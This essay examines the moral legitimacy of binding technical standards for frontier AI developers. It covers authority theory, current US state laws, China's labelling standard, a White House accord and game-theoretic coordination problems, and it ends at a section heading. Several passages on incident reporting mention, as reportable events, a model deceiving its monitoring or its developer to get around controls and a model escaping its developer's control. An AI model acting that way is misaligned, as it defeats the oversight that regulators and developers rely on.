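# The legitimacy of binding technical standards set by AI regulators

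## What is a binding technical standard, and what would make one legitimate?

A binding technical standard is a detailed technical rule, such as a file format, a test metric or a numerical threshold, that the law requires some group of people or firms to follow. Governments have long set such standards for products like toys and car seats. In the 2020s they began to set them for artificial intelligence, and above all for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A standard is legitimate, in the sense used here, if whoever sets it has the moral right to make and enforce it. Whether a rule-maker has this right is harder to settle than whether a rule is valid law, which lawyers can usually tell by looking up who passed it and how. Political philosophers have argued over the moral question at least since Thomas Hobbes and John Locke in the seventeenth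 century.

Two invented rules will serve as examples throughout. Rule F (for format) requires every frontier developer to report any serious incident involving its models within seven days of discovering it, on one official form with fixed fields in a fixed order. Rule T (for threshold) requires a developer, before releasing a model, to run a named test that scores how much the model would help an untrained person make a biological weapon. If the model scores above 60 out of 100, the developer may not release it until it has a filter that blocks the dangerous requests and security against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system).

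Few people will care which order Rule F sets for the fields, as long as it sets one. They have more reason to care about the 60 in Rule T, because someone had to decide how much danger is too much in order to set it.

### Detailed rules and general duties

A legislature could simply tell developers to manage serious risks, without specifying how. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) compare general principles like this with specific rules for frontier AI in *From Principles to Rules*. Their example of a principle is that AI systems should be safe and secure, and their example of a rule is that developers must test for dangerous capabilities by following a set protocol. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier and less expensive to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, and they suit a regulator that does not yet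 know what behaviour would best serve its aim. Most real requirements fall somewhere between the two.

Requirements along that range differ in who makes the judgments and when, and this is the difference that matters for legitimacy. Under a duty to manage serious risks, the developer decides what counts as serious and what counts as managing it, and a regulator or court checks afterwards. Under Rule T, the regulator makes those decisions before it has seen the model. The rule applies even if a developer has good evidence that its model is harmless at 63.

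Schuett and colleagues recommended that policymakers begin mostly with principles, watch closely how developers comply, and become more specific as regulators learn. They listed the assumptions behind this advice, including that regulators have limited expertise and information and are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They granted that anyone who rejects these assumptions might want more rules sooner, and that some requirements could be rules from the start. Rule F looks like an easier candidate than Rule T, because designing a form takes much less knowledge of the risks than choosing a cut-off does.

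The word "standard" can be confusing because its meaning varies by field. American legal theorists often contrast "rules" with "standards", by which they mean open-ended requirements such as a duty of reasonable care. According to ANSI's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022), the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade defines a "standard" as voluntary and calls the mandatory kind a "technical regulation". A trade lawyer would therefore call Rules F and T technical regulations.

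### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

The trade lawyers' usage reflects where most technical standards come from. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) describes an ideal picture in which private non-profit bodies bring together mainly industry members, who agree on a solution to a technical problem and adopt it voluntarily. Governments had little reason to get involved, for example, when Blu-ray and HD DVD competed to be the format for video discs.

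Such standards can set definitions, formats, test methods, numerical limits or working procedures, often in great detail. The US federal standard for children's car seats, which the government wrote itself, is more than 18,000 words long and specifies the temperature for washing the test dummies' clothes. Rule F sets a format and a deadline. Rule T combines a test method, a numerical limit and a set of prescribed measures, and a regulator could get any one of these wrong while getting the others right.

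Something like Rule T already exists voluntarily. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each adopted a safety framework with capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls. But a company can change a threshold it set for itself. The law can remove that freedom in several ways, and American toy regulation combines two of them.

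ASTM, a private standards organisation, publishes a toy safety standard called F963. One of its rules requires any loose magnet small enough to count as a small part to have a flux index, a measure of magnetic strength, below 50. According to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), Congress made the ASTM standard mandatory by statute in 2008, and an agency regulation identifies which version is in force. Toy makers have had to meet six successive versions since 2009, the latest for toys made after April 20, 2024. A legislature could treat Rule T the same way, leaving the number to a private body and the choice of version to an agency, or it could write the 60 into the statute, in which case only another statute could change it.

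An agency can also bind firms to a private standard by citing it in a regulation, which American lawyers call incorporation by reference. The Office of the Federal Register's *Code of Federal Regulations Incorporation by Reference* explains that agencies do this primarily to make privately developed technical standards enforceable. The cited document then has the force of law, as if the government had printed it in full, although members of the public must generally pay for a copy. A one-sentence regulation could therefore turn an industry body's test into Rule T.

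The remaining way to make a standard binding is to make market access depend on it. American toy makers must certify that their products meet the standard. The European Union has a softer version. European standards bodies write harmonised standards to support product law, but the Ada Lovelace Institute points out that these are not mandatory. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains that a firm that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. A firm that does not follow it has to prove compliance by other means. Such a standard is not strictly binding, though a company with a release deadline may treat it as if it were. Weaker pressures exist too. A court may treat a standard as evidence of what reasonable firms do, and a government may buy only from firms that follow it.

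### Validity, legitimacy and belief

Suppose Rule T has become law by one of these routes. People might still dispute whether it is "legitimate", and they could mean different things by the word. Richard Fallon, a scholar of American constitutional law, distinguished legal, sociological and moral senses of it. He applied them to the US Constitution in *Legitimacy and the Constitution* (Fallon 2005) and to the rulings of the Supreme Court in *Author's Response* (Fallon 2020). The distinction also applies to regulators, with little adjustment. Below, "validity" means the legal sense, "belief in legitimacy" means the sociological sense, and "legitimacy" alone means the moral sense.

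A rule is legally valid if it passes the legal system's own tests for what counts as law, for instance that an authorised body enacted it by the correct procedure. Legitimacy, in Fallon's account, is a capacity to change people's moral rights and obligations. Public belief that a regime is legitimate may be mistaken. Fallon's example is the Nazi regime, which many Germans may have considered legitimate in the 1930s, although it had no moral legitimacy.

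Rule T could have any one of these properties without the other two. A legislature might write the rule into a statute and pick 60 because a favoured company's model scores 58 and its rival's scores 63. If the press then published correspondence revealing this motive, the rule would still be valid law unless a constitutional provision forbade it, but lawmakers would have had no moral right to impose it for that reason, and few people would think they did. Or an industry council with no legal powers might announce Rule T, knowing that its test is worthless. If developers, journalists and the public did not know this and all came to regard the rule as binding, it would be widely accepted but have neither legal force nor moral justification.

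It is harder to construct a case where a rule has moral legitimacy but lacks the legal and sociological kinds. Suppose a competent and fair-minded agency writes Rule T after hearing everyone concerned, but publishes it the day after its legal mandate expired, and the developers distrust the agency and think it has no business in the field. A philosopher who bases authority on how well people do by following it could say that the agency still has the moral right to impose the rule. One who bases authority on democratic procedure would probably disagree, because the expired mandate was what connected the agency to the voters. Fallon describes legal legitimacy as related in complex ways to the moral and sociological kinds, so the three are distinct but not wholly independent.

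Legitimacy also differs from correctness. Fallon holds that a legitimate ruling deserves respect, and typically obedience, even from people who think it mistaken. If the best cut-off for Rule T was 65, the regulator may still have had the right to set it at 60, while a blogger who posted the correct number would have no right to impose it on anybody. Fallon names democratic decision, substantive justice and fair procedure as possible sources of moral legitimacy, and he does not expect any government to achieve them perfectly. In his view, the American Constitution is only "minimally" legitimate, which is enough for it to deserve recognition, and it would be odd to require more of an AI regulator.

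### Three concepts of authority

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, substantially revised October 2025) sets out three concepts of political authority that a legitimate regulator might have. All three concern practical authority, which gives people reasons to act, rather than the theoretical authority of an expert, which gives people reasons to believe. When a laboratory tests a model and finds it dangerous, a developer has reason to believe the finding. A regulator that issues Rule T is trying to give the developer a reason not to release the model.

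The least demanding concept of political authority is a liberty to issue directives and enforce them by coercion. A regulator with this liberty does nothing wrong when it fines a developer for breaking Rule T, but the developer need not have had a duty to hold the model back, or even a duty not to interfere with enforcement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) raises two difficulties for the view that political authority is only this liberty. First, if the regulator has the right to decide the threshold, developers seem to have a duty at least not to act on a rival body's threshold. Second, if the developer has a duty to pay the fine, then the theory has to include duties after all. If it has no such duty, the theory is far from officials' own view, since they do not regard firms as free to avoid penalties whenever they can.

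A more demanding concept is a normative power, which is the ability to change people's duties, rights or permissions by following some procedure. For example, a person who makes a promise acquires a new duty, and a legislature that sets a speed limit of 55 miles per hour similarly gives every driver one. If a regulator has this power, then issuing Rule F gives a developer a new duty to use a particular incident form and a further duty not to obstruct enforcement. Some philosophers accept only the duty not to obstruct enforcement. On their view, the developer could ignore the form without doing wrong, but it could not shred its records when the inspectors arrive.

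The fullest concept is a claim-right to rule. It includes the liberty and the power, and adds that developers owe their duties to the regulator. A developer that reports late then wrongs the regulator, much as a debtor who misses a payment wrongs a creditor. Some theorists see this as a higher form of political community, because rulers and subjects recognise one another as free and equal. It is a lot to claim for a technical agency. If anyone holds such a right over AI developers, it is arguably the public, with the agency acting on its behalf.

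The power to impose duties is the most important concept for technical standards. When a developer knows the fine for breaking Rule T and still asks whether it has to follow the rule, it is asking about this power.

### Reasons that do not depend on content

People normally decide whether to do something on its merits, as when they weigh the health benefits of exercise against the time it takes. A duty of this kind seems to bind because of who gave the command rather than what it requires. Adams's *In Defense of Content-Independence* gives the example of a parent who tells a child to go to bed and, when the child asks why, answers "Because I told you to." The child would have been just as obliged to obey if the parent had said "Eat your peas", but would have had no obligation if a stranger had said to go to bed.

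Philosophers call a reason of this sort content-independent. Adams defines it as a reason whose existence and weight do not depend on the content of the directive, although the content does settle which action the reason favours. A developer would have the same duty to follow Rule F if the regulator had allowed nine days instead of seven, or put the fields in another order. But nobody would have a duty to use the identical form if a consulting firm had published it on its website.

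A developer may well have other reasons to do what a rule requires. If a model would help someone build a weapon, that is a reason not to release it, whether or not Rule T exists. Fines are also a reason, but one that depends on content, as Adams shows with the example of a robber. The victim has a strong reason to hand over a wallet if the robber threatens to kill them, but hardly any if the robber threatens to poke them weakly in the arm. If a regulator relied on fines alone, the strength of the developer's reason to comply would likewise rise and fall with the penalty.

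Reasons to obey a law regardless of its content seem to commit people to obeying monstrous laws. George Klosko, a political theorist, has argued that such reasons are at odds with limited government. Adams replies that a grossly unjust command discredits its source. A government that brought back slavery would show that it could not be trusted to judge anything, and so would lose its authority over that law and later ones. By the same reasoning, a regulator that knowingly approved a model for building weapons would forfeit its standing. Ordinary mistakes do not have this effect, because an authority whose errors never bound anyone would be no use for settling disagreements. A threshold set five points too low would therefore still bind. Adams's reply relies on a theory in which authority depends on good judgement, and Adams leaves defenders of democratic and consent theories to find their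 own replies.

A content-independent reason can also lose to stronger reasons. A developer could agree that Rule T gives it such a reason, weigh it against everything else it knows, and release the model anyway. Developers may need a regulator because they have to act alike, for example by using the same incident form or release threshold. The central question is whether that need gives the regulator a stronger kind of authority, called exclusionary authority, whose rules replace some of a developer's own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them.

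## Which technical rules bind frontier AI developers now?

Three American states have passed broad safety laws for frontier developers. Of these, only California's SB 53 is in force as of December 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although the Illinois law's heaviest duties begin in 2028. The lawyer Jonathan Tam reports that Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, and that Congress has not passed any of the bills that would create federal duties. The European Union regulates many of the same companies under its AI Act.

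The three state laws set deadlines and filing requirements that resemble Rule F. They also require each large company to choose, publish and keep to its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. None of the laws sets a test score above which a developer must hold back a model.

### Who the laws cover

All three states use the same two triggers, which are the amount of computing used to train a model and the developer's revenue. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations in the original training run and 3 × 10^25 in later training has therefore made a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates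 together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

These numbers resemble the 60 in Rule T in form, since each is a measured quantity at which duties begin. But training compute is at best a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and a developer that crosses the threshold must publish and report information but need not delay a release. Only California's legislature can change the numbers, but the state's Department of Technology must advise it every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that a definition covers them, and whether outsiders can check.

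| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Agency | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, an office of the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
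| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Left to the agency | How to report incidents; which federal rules count as equivalent | The same, plus the registration form and further reporting rules | How to report incidents; equivalent federal rules; the registration form |

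The main penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report incidents, but the statute that requires this sets no penalty for failing to do so. The fines for large developers are modest. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue floor, and a far smaller share for the biggest companies. A developer that cared only about the fines might sometimes find it worthwhile to break the rules.

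### Thresholds that developers choose

The central duty of a large developer is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document setting out how it manages catastrophic risk. SB 53 lists ten topics that the framework must cover, including how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, secures model weights, uses outside evaluators and responds to incidents. The New York and Illinois lists are nearly identical, though the text of New York's RAISE Act published by the State Senate requires a description "in detail".

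The legislatures defined catastrophic risk but left each developer to pick a test, decide what score is worrying and choose the safeguards that follow. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control.

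Suppose two large developers in California both adopt the test in Rule T. Developer A's framework requires a filter for models that score above 60, and Developer B's requires one above 75. Each then releases a model that scores 65, without a filter. Developer A faces a penalty for breaking its own framework, but Developer B does not, even if its model is just as dangerous. Developer A could have avoided the penalty by raising its threshold to 70 before the release and publishing the new framework and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 sets no minimum strictness that would rule out this change.

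This duty is closer to Rule T than to Rule F, because it can stop a release and because its numerical threshold reflects a judgment about how much danger is acceptable. But the company makes that judgment and the state enforces it, so the threshold is more like a promise the company must keep than a command from a regulator.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53's general approach of letting companies design their own risk management, since they hold much of the relevant expertise, while giving public bodies ways to check their claims. It adds that the resulting evidence can inform later rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Both positions are close to Schuett and colleagues' advice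 to begin mostly with principles.

The published frameworks may be hard to compare. In its findings, the California legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" because developers' voluntary disclosures had been uneven. But the ten topics standardise only the subjects that frameworks cover, not the tests or units. If Developer B had used a different test from Developer A, a reader could not tell from the numbers 60 and 75 which company was more careful.

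New York came closer to a direct limit on releases. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) records that the bill the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the deployment of models posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Like Rule T, the ban could have blocked a release, but it was a general principle with no test or number. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December while objecting that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the law into line with California's and left out the ban. The legislature could instead have addressed concerns about vagueness by adding a test to the ban, though it would then have had to defend that test.

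The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an outside check by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks and disclosures, describes any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. An auditor could therefore catch Developer A releasing a model above its own threshold, but the Act's list of required report contents does not include an opinion on whether Developer B's threshold is too high.

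The statute also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but doesn't otherwise specify a method. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and safety researchers may never have conducted a formal audit (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The first firms to do these audits may set the method themselves.

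### Reports, forms and deadlines

The incident rules are closer to Rule F. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York gives 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. Illinois also gives 72 hours from when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, and it requires the developer to report to the state's Attorney General as well as the agency. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

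Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Monday a developer finds logs that give it good reason to believe a model deceived its monitoring system in a dangerous way. Its New York and Illinois reports are due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, even if its engineers are still investigating. California's report is due more than a week later. The differences are inconvenient, but the developer can comply with all three laws by meeting the shortest deadline.

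Each agency must set up a mechanism for reports that include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Unlike Rule F, the statutes do not fix the order of the fields or the file type.

Deciding what must be reported involved more substantial judgments. Theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so under these laws a developer would not have to report a theft that hurt no one unless another part of the definition applied. The definition also covers some near misses, where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer has to judge whether the increase is material. A rule can therefore resemble Rule F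 in its deadline and form, but have a trigger that involves the sort of question that makes Rule T contentious.

Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must also publish a transparency report. Much of this is routine information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. Illinois requires these summaries in "a machine-readable format", to make claims about models easier to verify, but does not specify one. If companies choose incompatible file structures, anyone comparing their results will have to convert them first.

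The closest match to Rule F is the registration requirement in New York and Illinois. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement, filed in the form and manner the agency prescribes. New York requires renewal at least every two years and Illinois every year. A developer that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. The statement mostly covers names, addresses, owners and contact people, and has little to do with how dangerous the developer's models are.

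### What the agencies can add

The three laws differ more in the power they give to agencies than in the duties they impose on companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that California relies on recommendations to the legislature to keep its definitions current, while New York gives its regulator rulemaking authority. California's Office of Emergency Services runs the reporting system, but SB 53 expressly authorises it to adopt only regulations that recognise a federal incident-reporting regime as equivalent, which developers can then follow instead. Illinois's agency can recognise federal rules too, but only if they also require comparable audits.

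New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) may adopt any rules needed to implement the RAISE Act. It may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements, for example about what developers disclose after an incident. These powers would probably be enough to impose Rule F's fixed form. Rule T would be much harder to justify as implementing the act, because the act no longer limits releases. Hochul has said the state is studying further measures, including emergency shutdown mechanisms for models that act out of control (Infobae, *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas*, 2026).

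DIGIT has already settled some practical details. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register through an online portal by 1 January 2027. A new state research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit in November.

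The department's guidance also sets a deadline of 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter for a company's summary of the risks from its internal use of its models. The summary for January to March 2027 would be due on 30 April. The stakes are small, but the New York and California laws differ on who decides the schedule. A New York developer can follow a different schedule only if DIGIT agrees, while a California developer can choose any reasonable schedule and just has to inform the state.

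### China's labelling standard

China has written more technical detail into binding law than these states have, although on a different subject. Its mandatory national standard GB 45438-2025 prescribes how to label AI-generated content. (Recommended standards have the prefix "GB/T" instead of "GB".) The standard took effect on 1 September 2025, together with government measures that require the labels.

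The standard covers labels that people can see or hear and hidden labels in a file's metadata. In an image, for instance, the height of the label's lettering must be at least 5% of the image's shortest side. The metadata must follow a set structure that identifies the content as AI-generated and names the service that produced it. These requirements are much closer to Rule F than anything in the American statutes. The 5% could have been 4% or 6% without much harm, but software that looks for the hidden label works only if different companies write it the same way. Requiring labels at all is a more substantive choice, and a better metadata field would not satisfy people who object to it. The standard applies to services that generate or distribute content, whether or not they train frontier models.

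### The White House accord

At the federal level, the main instrument on companies' safety controls is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" is the same document under its formal title, as Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* makes clear. (A separate executive order in June set up voluntary government review of new models.)

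The six companies that signed the accord agreed to four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the whole arrangement. They will also meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

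Even if Trump is right, the companies' duty comes from having promised, so it does not show that the White House has any authority over them. A developer that had refused to sign would have no duty under the accord. The promises are also much less specific than Rules F and T, because they include no named test, numerical threshold or reporting deadline.

The accord could still gain some legal force through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, points out that public commitments may allow the FTC to punish companies that break them. The FTC Act forbids deceptive practices in commerce, and the agency generally has to show that a company's statement or practice was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their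 choices. If a developer falsely advertised that an independent auditor had checked its safety controls, the FTC would have a fairly simple case.

The agency has used this power to place companies that broke their public privacy promises under binding orders. In 2011 it charged Facebook with deceiving users about how it handled their data, and the company accepted an order governing its future conduct. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

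The accord would be harder to enforce in this way. Much of its language is vague. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a promise of "robust internal controls", and a company could argue that almost any serious effort satisfied it. A company could also argue that a political statement posted by the president is not a claim made to its customers. But under the accord, companies should develop AI in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public", which suggests that they expected customers to take notice. The FTC would also have to choose to bring the case, under an administration that prefers self-regulation.

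California's SB 53 provides another route. It already prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If a large developer falsely claimed that an outside auditor had examined its safeguards against biological weapons, California's Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million without waiting for the FTC. Neither route would require a company to hire an auditor if it had never signed the accord and had said nothing about audits.

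## What problems does a common rule solve?

The leading developers adopted capability thresholds voluntarily, so it is not obvious why they would need a common rule. The usual answer is that they have a coordination problem. Strictly, this means that what each party should do depends on what the others do, and that more than one shared pattern would work. But people also use the term when a company is afraid of being the only careful one, or when every company would gain by breaking an agreement that it wants the others to keep. These situations need different remedies, some of which do not involve a regulator.

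Game theorists distinguish these problems with payoff tables. In the tables below, developers A and B choose at the same time, and each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are invented. Each developer's payoff covers everything it cares about, which may include safety as well as profit. The tables leave out payoffs to anyone else.

### Picking a format

Suppose A and B want to read each other's incident reports. A's software already produces Format X, and B's produces Format Y.

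| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses X** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Each developer prefers its own format but would much rather switch than fail to match. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither developer can gain by changing its choice alone, but the developers have no way to settle on one. In a third equilibrium, each picks its own favourite with probability 3/5. They then match only 48% of the time and average 1.2 each, which is less than either would get by matching on the format it likes less.

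The economist Thomas Schelling tried a game with these same payoffs, in dollars, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). His players had to choose "heads" or "tails" without talking to their partners. Sixteen of the 22 A players chose heads, as did 15 of the 22 B players, although tails would have paid the B players more. Heads stood out because people habitually say it first, and each player could guess that the other would notice this. Schelling called such an option a focal point, and philosophers call it salient.

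An announcement can make an option salient too. If a regulator publicly named Format X, A and B would each expect the other to use it, so both would use it without any threat of a fine. An announcement by a trade association or the industry's largest company could have the same effect, provided no equally prominent body named Format Y.

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis explained how a solution like this lasts. He defined a convention as a regularity that almost everyone in a group follows, expects the others to follow, and prefers to follow as long as the others do. There must also be a different regularity that could have served instead, and all of this must be common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and residents settled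 into a convention that the original caller would ring back. Past practice was enough to keep it going. Likewise, once A and B had exchanged a few reports in Format X, they would have a reason to keep using it even if whoever announced it had gone out of business.

State agencies could have this problem among themselves. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* lists incident reporting among the shared elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws that could become a de facto national standard. In its *Public policy agenda*, OpenAI asks for harmonised standards that reduce fragmentation. If three agencies each prescribed a different form, most of the burden would fall on developers, even though any one of the forms would probably be adequate.

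### Being the only careful company

Testing a model can cost much more than filling in a form. In the next two tables, "test" means running Rule T's test and, if the model fails, holding it back until the safeguards are ready. "Skip" means releasing the model without doing this.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A skips** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both developers do best if both test. A developer that tests alone does worst, because it loses customers to a rival whose model is still on the market. Game theorists call this an assurance game, since each developer will test if it is sure enough that the other will too.

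The payoffs determine how sure A must be that B will test. If A thinks B will test with probability *p*, testing is worth 4*p* to A on average, and skipping is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Testing is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. This condition gets harder to meet as the number of rivals grows. Suppose the good outcome requires all five of A's rivals to test, and A thinks each has an independent 90% chance of testing. The chance that all five test is about 59%, which is below two-thirds, so A will skip even though it expects each rival to test.

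Credible public information can solve this problem without any penalty. The White House accord supplies some, but its promises are vague, and A cannot tell from B's signature whether B would hold back a valuable model. A would be more convinced if an independent auditor published a finding that B had held one back last month.

Lewis's definition of a coordination problem excludes this game. It requires at least two outcomes in which nobody would have been better off if any one person, whether themselves or someone else, had acted differently. When both developers skip, A receives 2 but would have received 3 if B had tested. The developers can get stuck skipping, but skipping is not an acceptable alternative to testing in the way that Format Y is to Format X.

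### When skipping always pays

Now suppose that releasing early while a rival waits is the most profitable outcome of all.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A skips** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B tests, A gets 4 by skipping and 3 by testing. If B skips, A gets 1 by skipping and 0 by testing. Either way, A does better by skipping, and the same is true of B, so both skip and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had tested. Better information does not help, because A would skip even if it were certain that B would test. Since A's best choice doesn't depend on B's, this is not a coordination problem in the strict sense.

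Testing becomes the better choice regardless of what the other developer does only if the payoff from skipping it falls by more than 1 or the payoff from testing rises by more than 1. A fine must be larger than that if the regulator misses some violations, and above 2 if it catches only half. If one unit in the table were worth $10 million to a developer, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be only a tenth of what is needed, even if the regulator caught every violation.

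Rivals who meet repeatedly can sometimes keep each other testing without a fine. Suppose each developer tests until the other skips a test, then skips forever. A developer that skips first gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in every later round, so it does at least as well by testing if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. This works only if developers can see whether their rivals tested and if later rounds matter to them. An AI company might disregard later rounds if it believes that one early release could win it a permanent lead.

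### Where Rules F and T fit

The order of the fields in Rule F is a choice of format, but the duty to report can conflict with a developer's interests. A developer benefits from reading about its rivals' incidents, since it can check its own models for the same fault, but it risks bad publicity by reporting its own. As in the prisoner's dilemma, it may want everyone to report except itself. If a regulator only announced a form, companies might fill it in correctly but report only the incidents they did not mind disclosing.

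Part of Rule T also resembles a format, since scores are comparable only if developers use the same test, and several tests might be good enough. The main burden is having to hold back a model that fails, and that requirement creates an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma.

It is hard to tell which of these games real developers are playing, because in both a developer skips testing when it expects its rival to skip. Evidence of a race therefore fits either game. The games differ in what a developer does when it is confident that its rival is testing. The most useful evidence would be a case in which a developer knew its rivals had adopted a costly safeguard and faced no penalty for leaving it out. If developers in that position usually adopt the safeguard, they are probably playing the assurance game. If they adopt it only where outsiders can check, or relax it once their rivals have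 committed to it, the prisoner's dilemma is a better description.

From 2023, Anthropic had a policy of pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It dropped this commitment in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a conditional promise instead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can argue convincingly that they have contained catastrophic risk, it will at least match their overall level of risk reduction, and will delay its own models until it does.

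In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too, a statement quoted in Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). A developer with assurance payoffs would make the same promise, but it requires little of the company until the condition is met, which has not happened. The same work also describes a prisoner's dilemma. "The incentive to defect quietly is enormous," Anthropic wrote, in a passage quoted in Statement's *Tech Giant Anthropic Echoes Musk With Call for Global AI Pause*, because a company that continued while the others paused could inherit the lead.

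These statements are consistent if Anthropic thinks it has assurance payoffs and some rivals do not. Suppose A has the payoffs from the assurance game and B has those from the prisoner's dilemma. B will skip testing no matter what A does, and A, knowing this, will skip it too. A penalty above 1 would lead B to test, and A would then test without facing a penalty itself. So a developer that wants to be careful may have as much reason to ask for enforcement as one that would cheat without it.

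The same company can also face different problems with different safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic still commits to its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors do. That testing and filtering is apparently worth it even for a company acting alone, so neither table applies. But security that could stop a hostile state from stealing model weights is far more expensive, and it has become a recommendation for the whole industry. A common rule would make the most difference for safeguards like this.

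Williams and Freund also report that Anthropic's old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a capability threshold, because crossing one would have triggered very burdensome measures or even a pause. The same problem affects any scheme based on public information, so a developer that hears its rival's model passed a test needs to know who ran the test.

### Why companies ask for rules

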